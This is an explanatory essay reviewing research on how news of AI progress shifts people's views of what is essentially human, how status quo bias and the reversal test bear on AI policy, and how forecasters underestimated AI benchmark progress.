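Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI: doing computations, using language, implementing rules, forecasting, using logic, communicating, recognising faces, remembering, sensing temperatures and detecting sounds. They intended the other ten to be distinctively human: having culture, beliefs, a sense of humour, morals, spirituality, desires, a personality and relationships, and feeling happiness and love.

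To check the list, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each attribute. People rated humans as more capable of all 20, even doing computations, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. The two labels therefore describe what people believed about AI at the time, which may differ from what it could do.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read one of two articles. One was called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other described the remarkable features of trees. They all then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships, than those who had read about trees, but they did not give lower ratings to the shared ones.

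Three more experiments dealt with other explanations. One tested whether the shift came from seeing a nonhuman thing in human terms, and another whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, Santoro and Monin left out the article and only mentioned that AI was improving, which was enough to produce the same shift.

In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. They wonder whether people who now use these models routinely still feel threatened by news of progress. Monin speculated to Simmons that the effect was probably growing, because people were constantly hearing about new achievements.

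### Half of the goalposts claim

Someone who moves the goalposts gives less weight to the tests AI has passed and more to the tests it still fails. Santoro and Monin predicted both changes but found only the second. Santoro said people didn't call logic less central to human nature even if humans were no longer the best at it.

The increase alone can still make AI look further behind. Suppose someone rates each of 10 shared attributes 5 for importance and each of 10 distinctive ones 6, and thinks AI has all of the shared attributes and none of the distinctive ones. AI then has 50 of the 110 available points, or 45%. If news of AI progress raises the rating of each distinctive attribute to 6.5, AI's score falls to 50 of 115 points, or 43%. The loss is small in this invented case, and AI would more than make up for it by gaining one distinctive attribute, which would bring it to 56.5 points,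 or 49%.

These results don't show a moving-goalposts illusion, because the 20 ratings don't measure how far people think AI has advanced. A person could decide that humour is central to being human and still think AI is advancing frighteningly fast.

Whether the shift is a bias is also debatable. No outcome can show how essential love is to being human, so the ratings can't be judged by their accuracy. Calling the shift a bias requires arguing that news about machines is irrelevant to what is essential in people. That is plausible if "essential" means what a human life can't do without. If it means what sets humans apart, the news is plainly relevant, but then people should also have lowered their ratings for language and logic.

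### Whether people also demote what machines can do

*Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (2020) also found the increase in an earlier set of experiments. Its preliminary study found that a human Go champion's defeat by AI threatened the idea of people as rational and refined. People prompted to compare humans with machines then put more emphasis on other attributes, such as emotional responsiveness. The explanation comes from social identity theory, in which people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups. When a rival group catches up on one trait, they can keep their group distinct by comparing the groups on another.

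*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 920 people in China on agency, the capacity to think and act, which includes planning and communicating. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

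| Experiment | People | Robots described as close to humans | Robots described as far from humans | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robots have high or low agency | 240 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 5.01 |
| 2. The same two texts | 350 | 4.85 | 5.27 | not included |
| 3. Robots' agency is like humans' or fundamentally different | 330 | 4.63 | 4.84 | not included |

In the first experiment, people who read about ChatGPT scored 0.46 standard deviations below those who read nothing, a moderate effect. The Roomba text made no significant difference compared with no text, so the change in people's answers came from praise for robots. In the other two experiments, people also rated capacities for experience, such as having desires and emotions, and those ratings stayed at about 6.2 whatever people had read. People gave lower ratings to capacities that machines had but didn't give higher ratings to those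 that machines lacked, which is the reverse of Santoro and Monin's result.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the conflicting results. One is that earlier lists of shared attributes included things machines have long done, such as computing and detecting sounds, which people may already have rated low. The other is that both groups in their second experiment read about robots, which could have raised both groups' ratings for experience. The first reason can't fully explain the conflict, because Santoro and Monin's list also included language and logic, which they describe as defining features of humanity for centuries.

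The wording of the question may matter more. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an ability is to being human, while Xu and colleagues asked whether it is more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who has just learned that ChatGPT is good at planning could answer closer to the robot end of Xu and colleagues' scale because planning now seems more essential to robots, even if they still think it just as essential to humans. Repeating Xu and colleagues' experiments with Santoro and Monin's question would show whether people see an ability as less essential to being human once machines have it.

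### Art before and after ChatGPT

*Moving the Goal Posts* examines whether AI also changes how people judge work by other people. Its observational part covers discussions in art forums on Reddit and critics' reviews on Artnet, an art website. After the release of ChatGPT, people on both sites treated criteria that don't apply to AI as more important and valuable relative to criteria that do. The personal experience behind a work would be a natural example of a criterion that hardly applies to AI, and the use of colour of one that does.

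The comparison shows that the criteria changed but not that AI changed them, since other things happened in the art world over the same period. ChatGPT's release is only a rough marker for the arrival of AI art, because ChatGPT generates text and programs that generate pictures had reached the public some months earlier. The average opinion could also have shifted without anyone changing their mind, if artists who were worried about AI joined the forums. The evidence is stronger because the shift appeared among both amateurs and professional critics, but both groups were following the same news.

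The preregistered experiment deals with these problems by controlling what people saw. Some participants evaluated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others evaluated only human-made sculptures. When rating the human-made sculpture, those who had started with the AI-made one gave more importance to criteria that are less applicable to AI. Seeing AI art can therefore change people's criteria within a single session. The experiment doesn't show whether the change lasts or whether it explains what happened on Reddit. It also doesn't show that AI has to be involved, because seeing a mass-produced ornament first might have made people care more about the artist's intentions in the same way.

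People in this experiment applied their new criteria to human artists. Someone who invents a requirement only to deny credit to machines would have no reason to apply it to humans, so the shift looks more like a real change in what people value. It also means that people may now rate a sculptor lower for lacking something that nobody looked for before machines could sculpt.

### When humanlike machines make people seem less human

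All these experiments found some form of contrast, in which people respond to capable machines by stressing how humans differ. Psychologists have also found the opposite, called assimilation, in which machines and people come to seem more alike. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that when someone starts to see a robot as having some kind of mind, assimilation raises their view of robots but also lowers their view of other people.

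In the first study, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also more willing to support harsh treatment of workers, such as replacing their meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms. Their average support was 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 among those who saw parkour.

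Kim and McGill measured the change more directly. They gave 280 people an article that described AI either as emotionally gifted or as unable to feel anything. The participants then rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human).

| | AI described as emotionally gifted | AI described as unable to feel |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of AI | 41 | 27 |
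| Rating of a random stranger | 78 | 83 |
| Chose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one | 65% | 52% |

Everyone read about harsh working conditions at Amazon before choosing a gift card, so Kim and McGill took choosing Amazon as a sign of caring less about its workers. One weakness of the study is that every participant read about AI. Reading about the emotionally gifted AI may have lowered the stranger's rating, as Kim and McGill argue, but the other article may also have raised it by reminding people of what machines lack. That would be a contrast effect, similar to what Santoro and Monin found.

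Whether people show contrast or assimilation depends partly on how extreme the machine is. In the model Kim and McGill use, people include a moderate, fairly typical example in their picture of a category, and judge the category to be more like it. They exclude an extreme example and use it as a standard of comparison. In one experiment, people rated themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, but less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan.

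Kim and McGill tested this with 451 people and the same two Atlas videos. Half also read that the robot had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision. The scores below measure, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much people then denied human qualities to other people.

| | Dancing robot | Parkour robot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate abilities | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Moderate abilities plus superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

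The dancing robot made people seem less human than the parkour robot did when its abilities were moderate, but more human when it had superhuman vision. Superhuman vision made no significant difference for the parkour robot, so an extreme ability had an effect only when the robot also seemed to have a mind to some extent.

The kind of ability also matters. In a study with 651 people, readers saw other people as less human after reading about a fictional AI therapist that responded to emotions than after reading about a modest survey-analysis program (3.12 against 2.86, with higher scores meaning less human). The score for a brilliant diagnostic AI with no emotional skill was 2.92, not significantly different from that for the survey program. If this holds more widely, news of an AI that proves theorems should have little of this effect, while a companion chatbot that seems to care about its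 user could have a considerable one.

Contrast and assimilation can also occur in the same person, because the experiments measure different things. Santoro and Monin asked how much an attribute matters to being human, while Kim and McGill mostly asked how much of it people have. After talking with a sympathetic chatbot, someone could conclude both that feelings are the most important thing about being human and that the average stranger's feelings are rather shallow.

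### Threatened identity or drifting standards

Most research on the AI effect attributes it to a threat to human identity. The explanation is that people want humans to be special, so as machines catch up in some areas, people stress whatever machines still lack. Xu and colleagues tried to measure this threat in their second experiment. People who read about ChatGPT felt more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring, and those who felt this rated agency as slightly less essential to humans. But this feeling statistically accounted for only about a fifth of the difference between the groups (0.08 of 0.42 points).

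Their measure of threat is also imperfect. One of its three statements is that the development of robots blurs the boundaries between humans and machines, and a person can agree with that without feeling threatened, or even be pleased by it. The third experiment has a similar problem, because the text meant to increase the threat told readers that robots have humanlike agency, which changes what they believe about robots as well as how they feel about them.

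People's standards can also shift without a motive such as protecting their sense of being special. In 2018 Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from mostly purple to mostly blue, and asked which ones were blue. When blue dots became rare, people started calling dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. This continued even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist. The effect is called prevalence-induced concept change. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of staff who check identity documents, notes that it also affects judgements of whether a face looks threatening.

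Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a reviewer marks chatbot answers as good or bad. When the chatbot often writes nonsense, the reviewer marks that as bad. As nonsense becomes rare, the reviewer starts marking slightly bland answers as bad too. The number of bad marks could stay the same for years while the answers improve enormously, and the reviewer would believe that the chatbot had made no progress. The same drift could also lead people to exaggerate a danger. A safety tester who rarely sees seriously harmful behaviour might begin to count minor rudeness as harmful.

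This is far from certain, because rarity often has the opposite effect. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people who look for something rare typically become more reluctant to say they have found it, though the direction of the effect can depend on whether they are told after each answer if they were right. *How one block of trials influences the next* tested this with images of skin lesions and a large group of online volunteers. Rarity made people more reluctant to report disease when they got feedback, while those who got none leaned towards counting more lesions as disease, but that effect was not significant. None of these studies of rarity was about AI, but if judgements of AI follow the same pattern, standards should drift most on questions that nobody can settle, such as whether an answer shows real understanding, and much less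 on benchmarks with an answer key.

Drift is also a poor explanation for Santoro and Monin's result, because it takes a long run of examples, and their participants changed their ratings after reading one article or even a brief mention of AI. It more plausibly explains slow changes over years, when people see thousands of AI outputs that keep getting better.

To separate the two mechanisms, a researcher could ask people to judge whether short written answers show real understanding. The researcher would tell some people that students wrote the answers and others that an AI did. Half of the answers in everyone's first batch would be clearly bad. After that batch, the people who were told that an AI wrote the answers would read that AI was rapidly catching up with humans. In the second batch, bad answers would stay common for half of each group and become rare for the other half. The researcher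 would measure how much more often people reject the same borderline answers in the second batch than in the first.

| Supposed writer | Bad answers in second batch | If standards drift | If identity is threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Stay common | No change | No change |
| Students | Become rare | More rejections | No change |
| AI | Stay common | No change | More rejections |
| AI | Become rare | More rejections | More rejections |

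The groups who think they are judging students would give the clearest test of drift, because their answers don't threaten human identity. If both mechanisms operate, the last group should reject the most.

More rejections in the AI groups wouldn't prove that threat was the cause. People might instead conclude, as many did after Deep Blue, that a task doesn't require understanding if a machine can do it. The researcher could have some people first read about what makes humans unique and valuable. This reassurance should shrink the effect more if people are defending their identity than if they are revising a theory. It would also help to measure the threat to identity separately from practical threats such as losing a job. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, included both kinds of threat in an online study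 of 470 Americans.

### From criteria to perceived danger

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people, mainly to find out whether people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. They also measured how dangerous people think AI is. Participants did expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. They even thought that greater intelligence would make it more motivated to help others and avoid harm, although a system can become better at reaching its goals without getting better goals.

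In one pilot study, 331 people in Britain read one of two accounts of what experts think. One account predicted that AI would become far more intelligent than any human. The other said that chatbots only repeat words without really understanding them and that AI could never become smart in the way people are. People who read the second account rated the danger from AI in the near future at 4.05 out of 7, compared with 5.08 for those who read the first, a gap of 0.70 standard deviations.

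Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that moving the goalposts lowers perceived risk, because the dismissive account includes the familiar argument that AI's successes aren't real intelligence. But the account also includes a prediction that AI won't catch up for perhaps a thousand years, which alone could have reassured people. The researchers also supplied the argument, so the study can't show that people make it themselves when they hear that AI has improved.

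Other results from Myers and Everett suggest that the effect of progress on perceived danger depends on the kind of progress. In two more pilot studies, people thought an AI would be more dangerous after a sudden leap in its intelligence. But people rated an AI that had found a promising vaccine slightly less dangerous than one that had failed (4.07 against 4.39), though the evidence for a difference was weak. In a later study with 695 people, it made no difference to the danger rating whether experts had found the AI's intelligence to be very high or very low. Myers and Everett suggest that news of an AI's intelligence can make people both worry about what it could do and trust it more.

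None of these experiments measured both people's criteria for being human and their estimates of danger, so the effect of one on the other is untested, and even its direction is hard to guess. People who decide that morality and love are what make us human may conclude that machines are still far behind and therefore harmless, or they may become more afraid because machines are getting more powerful and have neither. An easy way to start testing this would be to add a question about danger to Santoro and Monin's 20 attributes.

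## Experiments on preferring things as they are

Samuelson and Zeckhauser reported the classic experiments on status quo preference in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions, none of them about AI.

### The 1988 experiments

In one question, students imagined they had inherited money from a great-uncle and chose between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Each student saw one of two versions. In the neutral version, the uncle left a sum of money. In the status quo version, he left a portfolio with a large part already invested in one of the four options, and the students could keep it or switch, with insignificant taxes and fees for switching.

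In another question, students chose how a national safety commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer highways. The table shows the percentage who chose each split.

| Cars / highways | When it was the current budget | When no budget was current | When another split was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| 60 / 40 | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| 50 / 50 | 32% | 21% | 24% |
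| 30 / 70 | 54% | 39% | 28% |

The simplest measure of the bias is the first column minus the last. For the 70/30 split it is 36 percentage points, and for the even split only 8. To get an average over six questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two lines to the results for all 66 options they had tested:

$$S = 0.17 + 0.83N \qquad\qquad A = 0.83N$$

Here *N* is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, *S* the share who choose it when it is the status quo, and *A* the share who choose it when another option is the status quo. *S* is always 17 points higher than *A*. The results look as if 17% of people kept whatever they had and the other 83% chose as they would have in the neutral version, though averages can't show that such a group exists.

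If two options are equally popular, making one the status quo leads 59% of people to choose it and 41% to choose the other. An option that 10% would choose in the neutral version rises to 25% when it is the status quo, while one that 80% would choose rises only to 83%. The bias was also weaker where people had stronger preferences, so opinions on AI policies that few people have thought about would be a natural place to look for it.

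The status quo also affected decisions about amounts. Students acting as water commissioner during a drought decided how much water a town should get. When the previous commissioner had given it 100,000 acre-feet, they gave it 153,000 on average, and when he had given it 300,000, they gave it 200,000. In both cases they moved a long way from the previous figure.

People's own earlier choices had a similar effect. In a question about leasing aircraft, 43% of people who faced a bad year first chose the larger fleet, compared with 57% of those who faced a bad year after a good one, even though changing the lease cost nothing. The groups had only 23 and 28 people.

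When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained the results, most students readily accepted that people in general behaved this way but were slightly sceptical that they did so themselves.

### What replicated

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, estimated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects as large as those it reported. They put the budget question and one about car colours to 311 Americans online. A year later they gave another 316 the same two questions, plus the investment question and one about college jobs.

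The budget result replicated strongly both times. Answers to the investment and job questions also mostly followed the expected pattern, although many of the differences for single options were not significant. The car colour result did not replicate. In the original study, people favoured whichever colour the dealer had available, but in the two new samples they did not do this consistently for any colour.

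Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons. Changing the colour costs almost nothing and involves little uncertainty, most people know which colours they like, and the dealer rather than the buyer had picked the available colour. Their study wasn't designed to test these explanations.

In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) had a chatbot ask 756 people, most of them in Britain, two-option versions of the budget, investment and job questions. Before answering, half did an easy task in the chat and half did a demanding one that involved arithmetic and memory.

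| Option | Easy task: status quo / alternative | Demanding task: status quo / alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 budget | 39% / 10% | 54% / 17% |
| Moderate-risk company | 76% / 79% | 85% / 75% |
| Prestigious college | 61% / 51% | 60% / 48% |

Only the budget differences were significant. Pilli and Nallur expected mental effort to strengthen the bias, and the results were in that direction, but the effect was too small to be conclusive. The other two questions may have shown no significant differences because the study was too small. With about 40 people in each group, a 17-point difference would reach significance less than half the time.

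The budget question has therefore held up best, and is also the closest to a decision about AI policy. But preferring the current budget may not be an error. Samuelson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that students who knew almost nothing about road safety could reasonably assume someone had picked it for a good reason. The wording may also have affected the answers. In the version Xiao and colleagues used, the neutral options were plain percentages, while the alternatives to the current budget were cuts to one programme and increases to the other, and people might have disliked the cuts.

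### Why people might favour what exists

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, is the most common explanation. *Inertia and loss aversion* (2006) traces it to work by Kahneman and Tversky. Suppose one AI policy brings 10 more units of medical progress, another brings 10 more units of safety, and people count losses double. Switching from either policy to the other then feels like losing 20 and gaining 10, so people keep whichever policy they have.

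Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, when roughly half should have wanted to trade. Bostrom and Ord point out that the students may have grown attached to their gifts, which needn't be irrational. They find this explanation less plausible for a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with reliable service and the other with cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with reliable service, 60% preferred to keep it and only 6% wanted the cheaper kind. Among customers with unreliable service, 58% preferred to keep it and 6% wanted the reliable kind. These households weren't randomly assigned, though, so some may have adapted to power cuts or cared less about them to begin with.

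Loss aversion can't be the whole explanation, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in questions that mentioned no gains or losses, such as which colour of car to choose. Regret may also contribute, since people tend to feel worse about harm that follows from their actions than about equal harm that follows from doing nothing. An official who fears regret may therefore avoid banning an AI system in case it turns out to be useful. But if the law requires a licence before release, the same fear could keep the official from granting one.

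Keeping the current option also saves effort. Someone who already understands their current health plan may compare it with one or two others and ignore the rest, which gives the current plan an advantage even if it isn't the best. People also tend to assume that whatever exists is good, and that it is better the longer it has existed. That assumption is much more reasonable for a budget, whose figures a committee presumably discussed, than for the pace of AI development, which nobody chose and which results from competition among many companies and governments.

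### When keeping the status quo is rational

*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) lists ordinary reasons to keep things as they are. The United States might be better off with metric units, but not by enough to justify the cost of switching. Someone happy with one brand of computer may not want to risk another. A cyclist may take a familiar route because working out the best one every day isn't worth the trouble.

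Nebel also argues that it can be rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. A town might keep its old library even if a new one would be slightly better. On this view, the library's existence is part of the reason to keep it, so the preference can be reasonable even if it would disappear without the library. This could justify some reluctance to replace human crafts or institutions with slightly better automated ones, but hardly with enormously better ones.

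Missing information can also make caution rational. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, models a person who can either cross grass that may hide a snake or take a long detour. If the chance of a snake is known, the person should take the detour when that chance exceeds

$$p_c = \frac{C_{\text{detour}} - C_{\text{safe crossing}}}{C_{\text{bite}} - C_{\text{safe crossing}}}$$

If a safe crossing carries no loss, a detour a loss of 2 and a bite a loss of 100, the detour is worth taking whenever the chance of a bite is above 2%, even though the snake will almost certainly not be there.

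When the chance is unknown, the person learns about it only by crossing. De Lara proves that the best strategy has at most two phases. The person crosses until a bite makes the risk look too high, then takes the detour for good, because the detour provides no evidence that could change the decision. This strategy is rational, but after an unlucky bite the person may overestimate the danger and never discover the mistake.

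A society that stopped developing AI after an accident could be stuck in the same way. But De Lara's walker survives the bite and can learn from it, which nobody could do after extinction. The detour's drawback is also known, whereas nobody knows the full consequences of continuing or stopping AI development.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to detect an irrational status quo preference in an argument, where an experiment isn't possible. Their example was a safe, affordable technology for raising human intelligence, which many people think would do more harm than good. The reversal test has four steps:

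1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, such as average intelligence, that a person thinks would make things worse overall.
2. Ask the person about changing the same quantity in the opposite direction.
3. If that would also make things worse, ask why the present value is better than the values on either side.
4. If the person has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The test relies on the fact that a quantity can usually take many values, and at most of them a small change in one direction or the other would improve things. The current value is therefore unlikely to be one of the few exceptions unless there is a reason for it to be. For example, evolution has probably kept the human heart about the right size for the body, so it is reasonable to oppose both larger and smaller hearts. Bostrom and Ord also note that the test is less informative about large changes, because a wide range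 of values is more likely to include a best one.

Some defenders of the status quo say that it isn't ideal but that changing it would be too costly or risky. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test to address this argument. In their example, a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. Scientists have a permanent gene therapy that would raise it by the same amount, and most people would use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless someone intervenes. Most people wouldn't add more poison to prevent this. The result is the same as if everyone had taken the therapy without any poisoning, so people who give these two answers have a strong reason to favour the therapy today.

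The second answer already accounts for the risks and costs of living with higher intelligence. Someone who thought they outweighed the benefits should want to keep the poison.

Philosophers disagree about how widely these tests apply. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that the tests are useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way to meet the burden of proof. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) suggests that the inclination to keep things as they are may have lasting adaptive value. That could justify a general preference for caution, but it doesn't explain why any particular quantity is at its best value.

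### Testing views on the pace of AI

Suppose a minister opposes a rule that would slow AI development by a tenth. In the reversal test, we then ask whether the minister would support a subsidy that sped it up by a tenth. If so, the minister passes, because they consistently prefer faster progress. A campaigner who supports the rule and opposes the subsidy also passes. Only someone who opposes both has to explain why the present pace is best. Passing the test doesn't show that a view is correct, since the minister and the campaigner both pass with opposing views.

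It isn't enough for the minister to say that slowing down would delay new medicines and speeding up would leave less time for safety work. Both could be true at almost any pace. The minister has to show that the benefits and harms balance at today's pace in particular, as they do in this invented example:

| Change in pace | Change in benefits | Change in harms | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth slower | −6 | −5 | −1 |
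| A tenth faster | +4 | +7 | −3 |

If slowing down reduced harms by 8 instead of 5, it would be an improvement of 2, and the minister's position would fail.

Companies choose a pace that suits them. They wouldn't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, which suggests that they go too fast, and they don't receive most of the benefit of curing a disease, which suggests that they go too slowly. These errors are unlikely to cancel out exactly, which would weaken an argument from the minister that competition has already found the right pace, much as evolution found the right size for the heart.

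For the double reversal test, suppose an earthquake closes several chip factories, which would slow AI development by a tenth. Should governments build replacements to keep up the pace? If the minister says yes, suppose the damaged factories later reopen, which would raise the pace to a tenth above its original level. Should governments now close the replacements? If the minister says no, it seems the minister should also support building extra factories today, without an earthquake.

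The test can also favour slowing down. Suppose a new algorithm is about to speed up AI development by a tenth, and the minister would offset this with a permanent limit on computing power. Later the algorithm stops helping, so the limit would push the pace below its original level. If the minister would keep the limit anyway, that is a reason to adopt it now. Someone who would restore the original pace in every case is consistent, but still has to explain why that pace is better than a faster or slower one.

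### Transition costs, irreversibility and uncertainty

The minister might reply that a slower pace would be better but not worth the money and effort needed to bring it about. Bostrom and Ord answer a similar objection by saying that a transition takes money and effort only once, while its benefits last. That answer is weaker here because governments would have to keep paying inspectors and persuading other countries to comply. If the yearly burden of enforcement outweighed the yearly benefit of a slower pace, it would be rational to leave the pace alone. But then the minister should welcome a slowdown that needed no enforcement, such as one caused by investors losing interest, and would need another reason to try to prevent it.

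Irreversibility is a better reason to oppose speeding up than to oppose slowing down. Nobody can undo a dangerous discovery, whereas companies can usually resume work after a delay. But delays can also do permanent harm. People may die waiting for a treatment, and a country that slows down alone may lose a lead it can't regain. Slowing down alone can change who leads as well as how fast AI advances, so the minister could oppose it and still support slowing down together with other countries. A fair reversal test has to change only the pace.

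The last reply is that nobody knows what a different pace would bring. Bostrom and Ord point out that unexpected results can also be good, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected harm from a change is greater than the expected benefit. People usually understand the familiar option best. Someone who keeps an old computer, for example, knows roughly what next year with it will be like. But keeping the present pace of AI development is also uncertain, because it will bring systems next year that nobody has used before.

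### Which way the bias cuts

Each side of the debate about AI risk accuses the other of status quo bias. Those who worry about AI say people dismiss warnings because they are used to the world as it is and don't want to disrupt it with new rules. Those who think the danger is exaggerated say people overvalue what they have and fear anything new, as some did with nuclear power and genetic engineering. Bostrom and Ord used the reversal test against opponents of a new technology, and both later wrote books warning about existential risk from AI.

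The first accusation often combines an expectation that things won't change with a preference for keeping them as they are. The experiments in this section are evidence only about the preference, so they don't show that people underestimate the chance of a disaster.

These experiments also don't show that people overestimate AI risk. A person who dislikes change might exaggerate the dangers of AI to justify opposing it, or play them down to justify opposing regulation. In both cases the preference would shape the risk estimate, but none of the experiments measured whether that happens.

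Status quo bias could lead the same person to resist both AI and its regulation. Someone might oppose letting an AI system read medical scans, then defend it once hospitals have used it for ten years. They might also oppose a law that requires safety tests, then object when a government tries to repeal it. Xiao and colleagues describe evidence of this bias from car insurance. When drivers in Pennsylvania could pay less by giving up part of their right to sue, 75% kept the full right. In New Jersey, where drivers started with a limited right and could pay more for the full one, only 20% did so.

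### What counts as the status quo

The double reversal test works because "the status quo" can mean either the present value of some quantity or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. When the water is clean, these are the same, but once a poison in the water threatens to lower intelligence, keeping intelligence at its present level requires action.

With AI development already under way, the two meanings are always different. Keeping AI systems as capable as they are today would require stopping work on better ones, while not intervening means that they keep improving. People can have other things in mind as well, and preserving each of them would require something different:

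| What stays the same | What that requires |
|---|---|
| The abilities of AI systems | A halt to work on more capable ones |
| The pace of improvement | Offsetting anything that would speed it up or slow it down |
| The law | No new rules and no repeals |
| Which decisions people make themselves | Limits on how organisations use AI |

Even "the present pace" is ambiguous. Suppose a system's score on some measure goes from 10 to 20 to 40 in successive years. If the pace stays the same, next year's score could be 60, because the last gain was 20, or 80, because the score has been doubling. A policy that kept the gain at 20 would look like a slowdown to someone who measures pace by doublings.

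People can also feel committed to a project because it is already under way. Samuelson and Zeckhauser mention an investigation of the Teton Dam disaster, which found that the US Bureau of Reclamation had never stopped building a dam once it had started, even when it found safety flaws during construction. They attribute such cases partly to sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered. A company that has spent billions on an AI model could feel the same pressure to release it. But finishing a nearly complete model also costs less than building a new one, which is a legitimate reason to continue, so a decision to go ahead isn't enough to show bias.

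### The missing experiment on AI policy

Published experiments that vary the stated default in a choice about AI policy are very hard to find. Pilli and Nallur's study involved AI only because a chatbot asked the questions. The claim that status quo bias shapes views on regulating AI therefore rests on studies of budgets, investments, jobs and electricity.

An experiment on status quo bias in judging AI policy would be easy to run. A researcher could describe a rule requiring outside experts to test powerful AI models before release. One group would read that the rule is in force and choose whether to keep or repeal it. Another would read that there is no such rule and choose whether to introduce it. A third would choose between having the rule and not having it, with neither described as the current policy. If the third group split evenly, Samuelson and Zeckhauser's average result implies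 that 59% of the first group and 41% of the second would support the rule. The researcher would need about 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two.

People might also take the existence of a rule as evidence that experts had approved it. To separate this from a preference for whatever exists, the researcher could tell some participants that the current policy resulted from a clerical error. If they still favoured it, they could hardly be doing so because they trusted whoever chose it. The researcher could also ask all participants how dangerous they think AI is, to see whether the stated default changes their view of the risk or only their choice of policy.

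## Forecasting records: do forecasters expect too little change?

An expectation of no change, unlike a preference for the status quo, can turn out to be false. Checking such an expectation requires numerical forecasts that people wrote down before anyone knew the outcome.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a forecast that went badly. In 2022 the institute asked superforecasters and experts when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters were generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions, and the experts worked in the fields that the questions covered. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

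### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability *p* that someone gave an event and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters' 2.3% probability of an AI gold medal scores (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% scores (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84. The scores are close even though the experts thought the medal nearly four times as likely. Betting odds show the difference better. For every dollar that others staked on AI, a superforecaster taking bets at odds matching 2.3% would have lost about $42, and an expert taking them at odds matching 8.6% would have lost about $11.

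A terrible score on one question doesn't prove bias. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the average score over many such events is

$$E[B] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term disappears only when the forecaster reports the true chance, so honest forecasting gives the best score on average. The second term is due to luck, which skill can't remove. An event with a true chance of 2.3% happens about once in 43 tries, and when it does, even a forecaster who said exactly 2.3% scores 0.95.

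### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad question was part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI went on to achieve.

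| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, and their 43.5% forecast for QuALITY was barely an error, since events with that probability happen nearly half the time.

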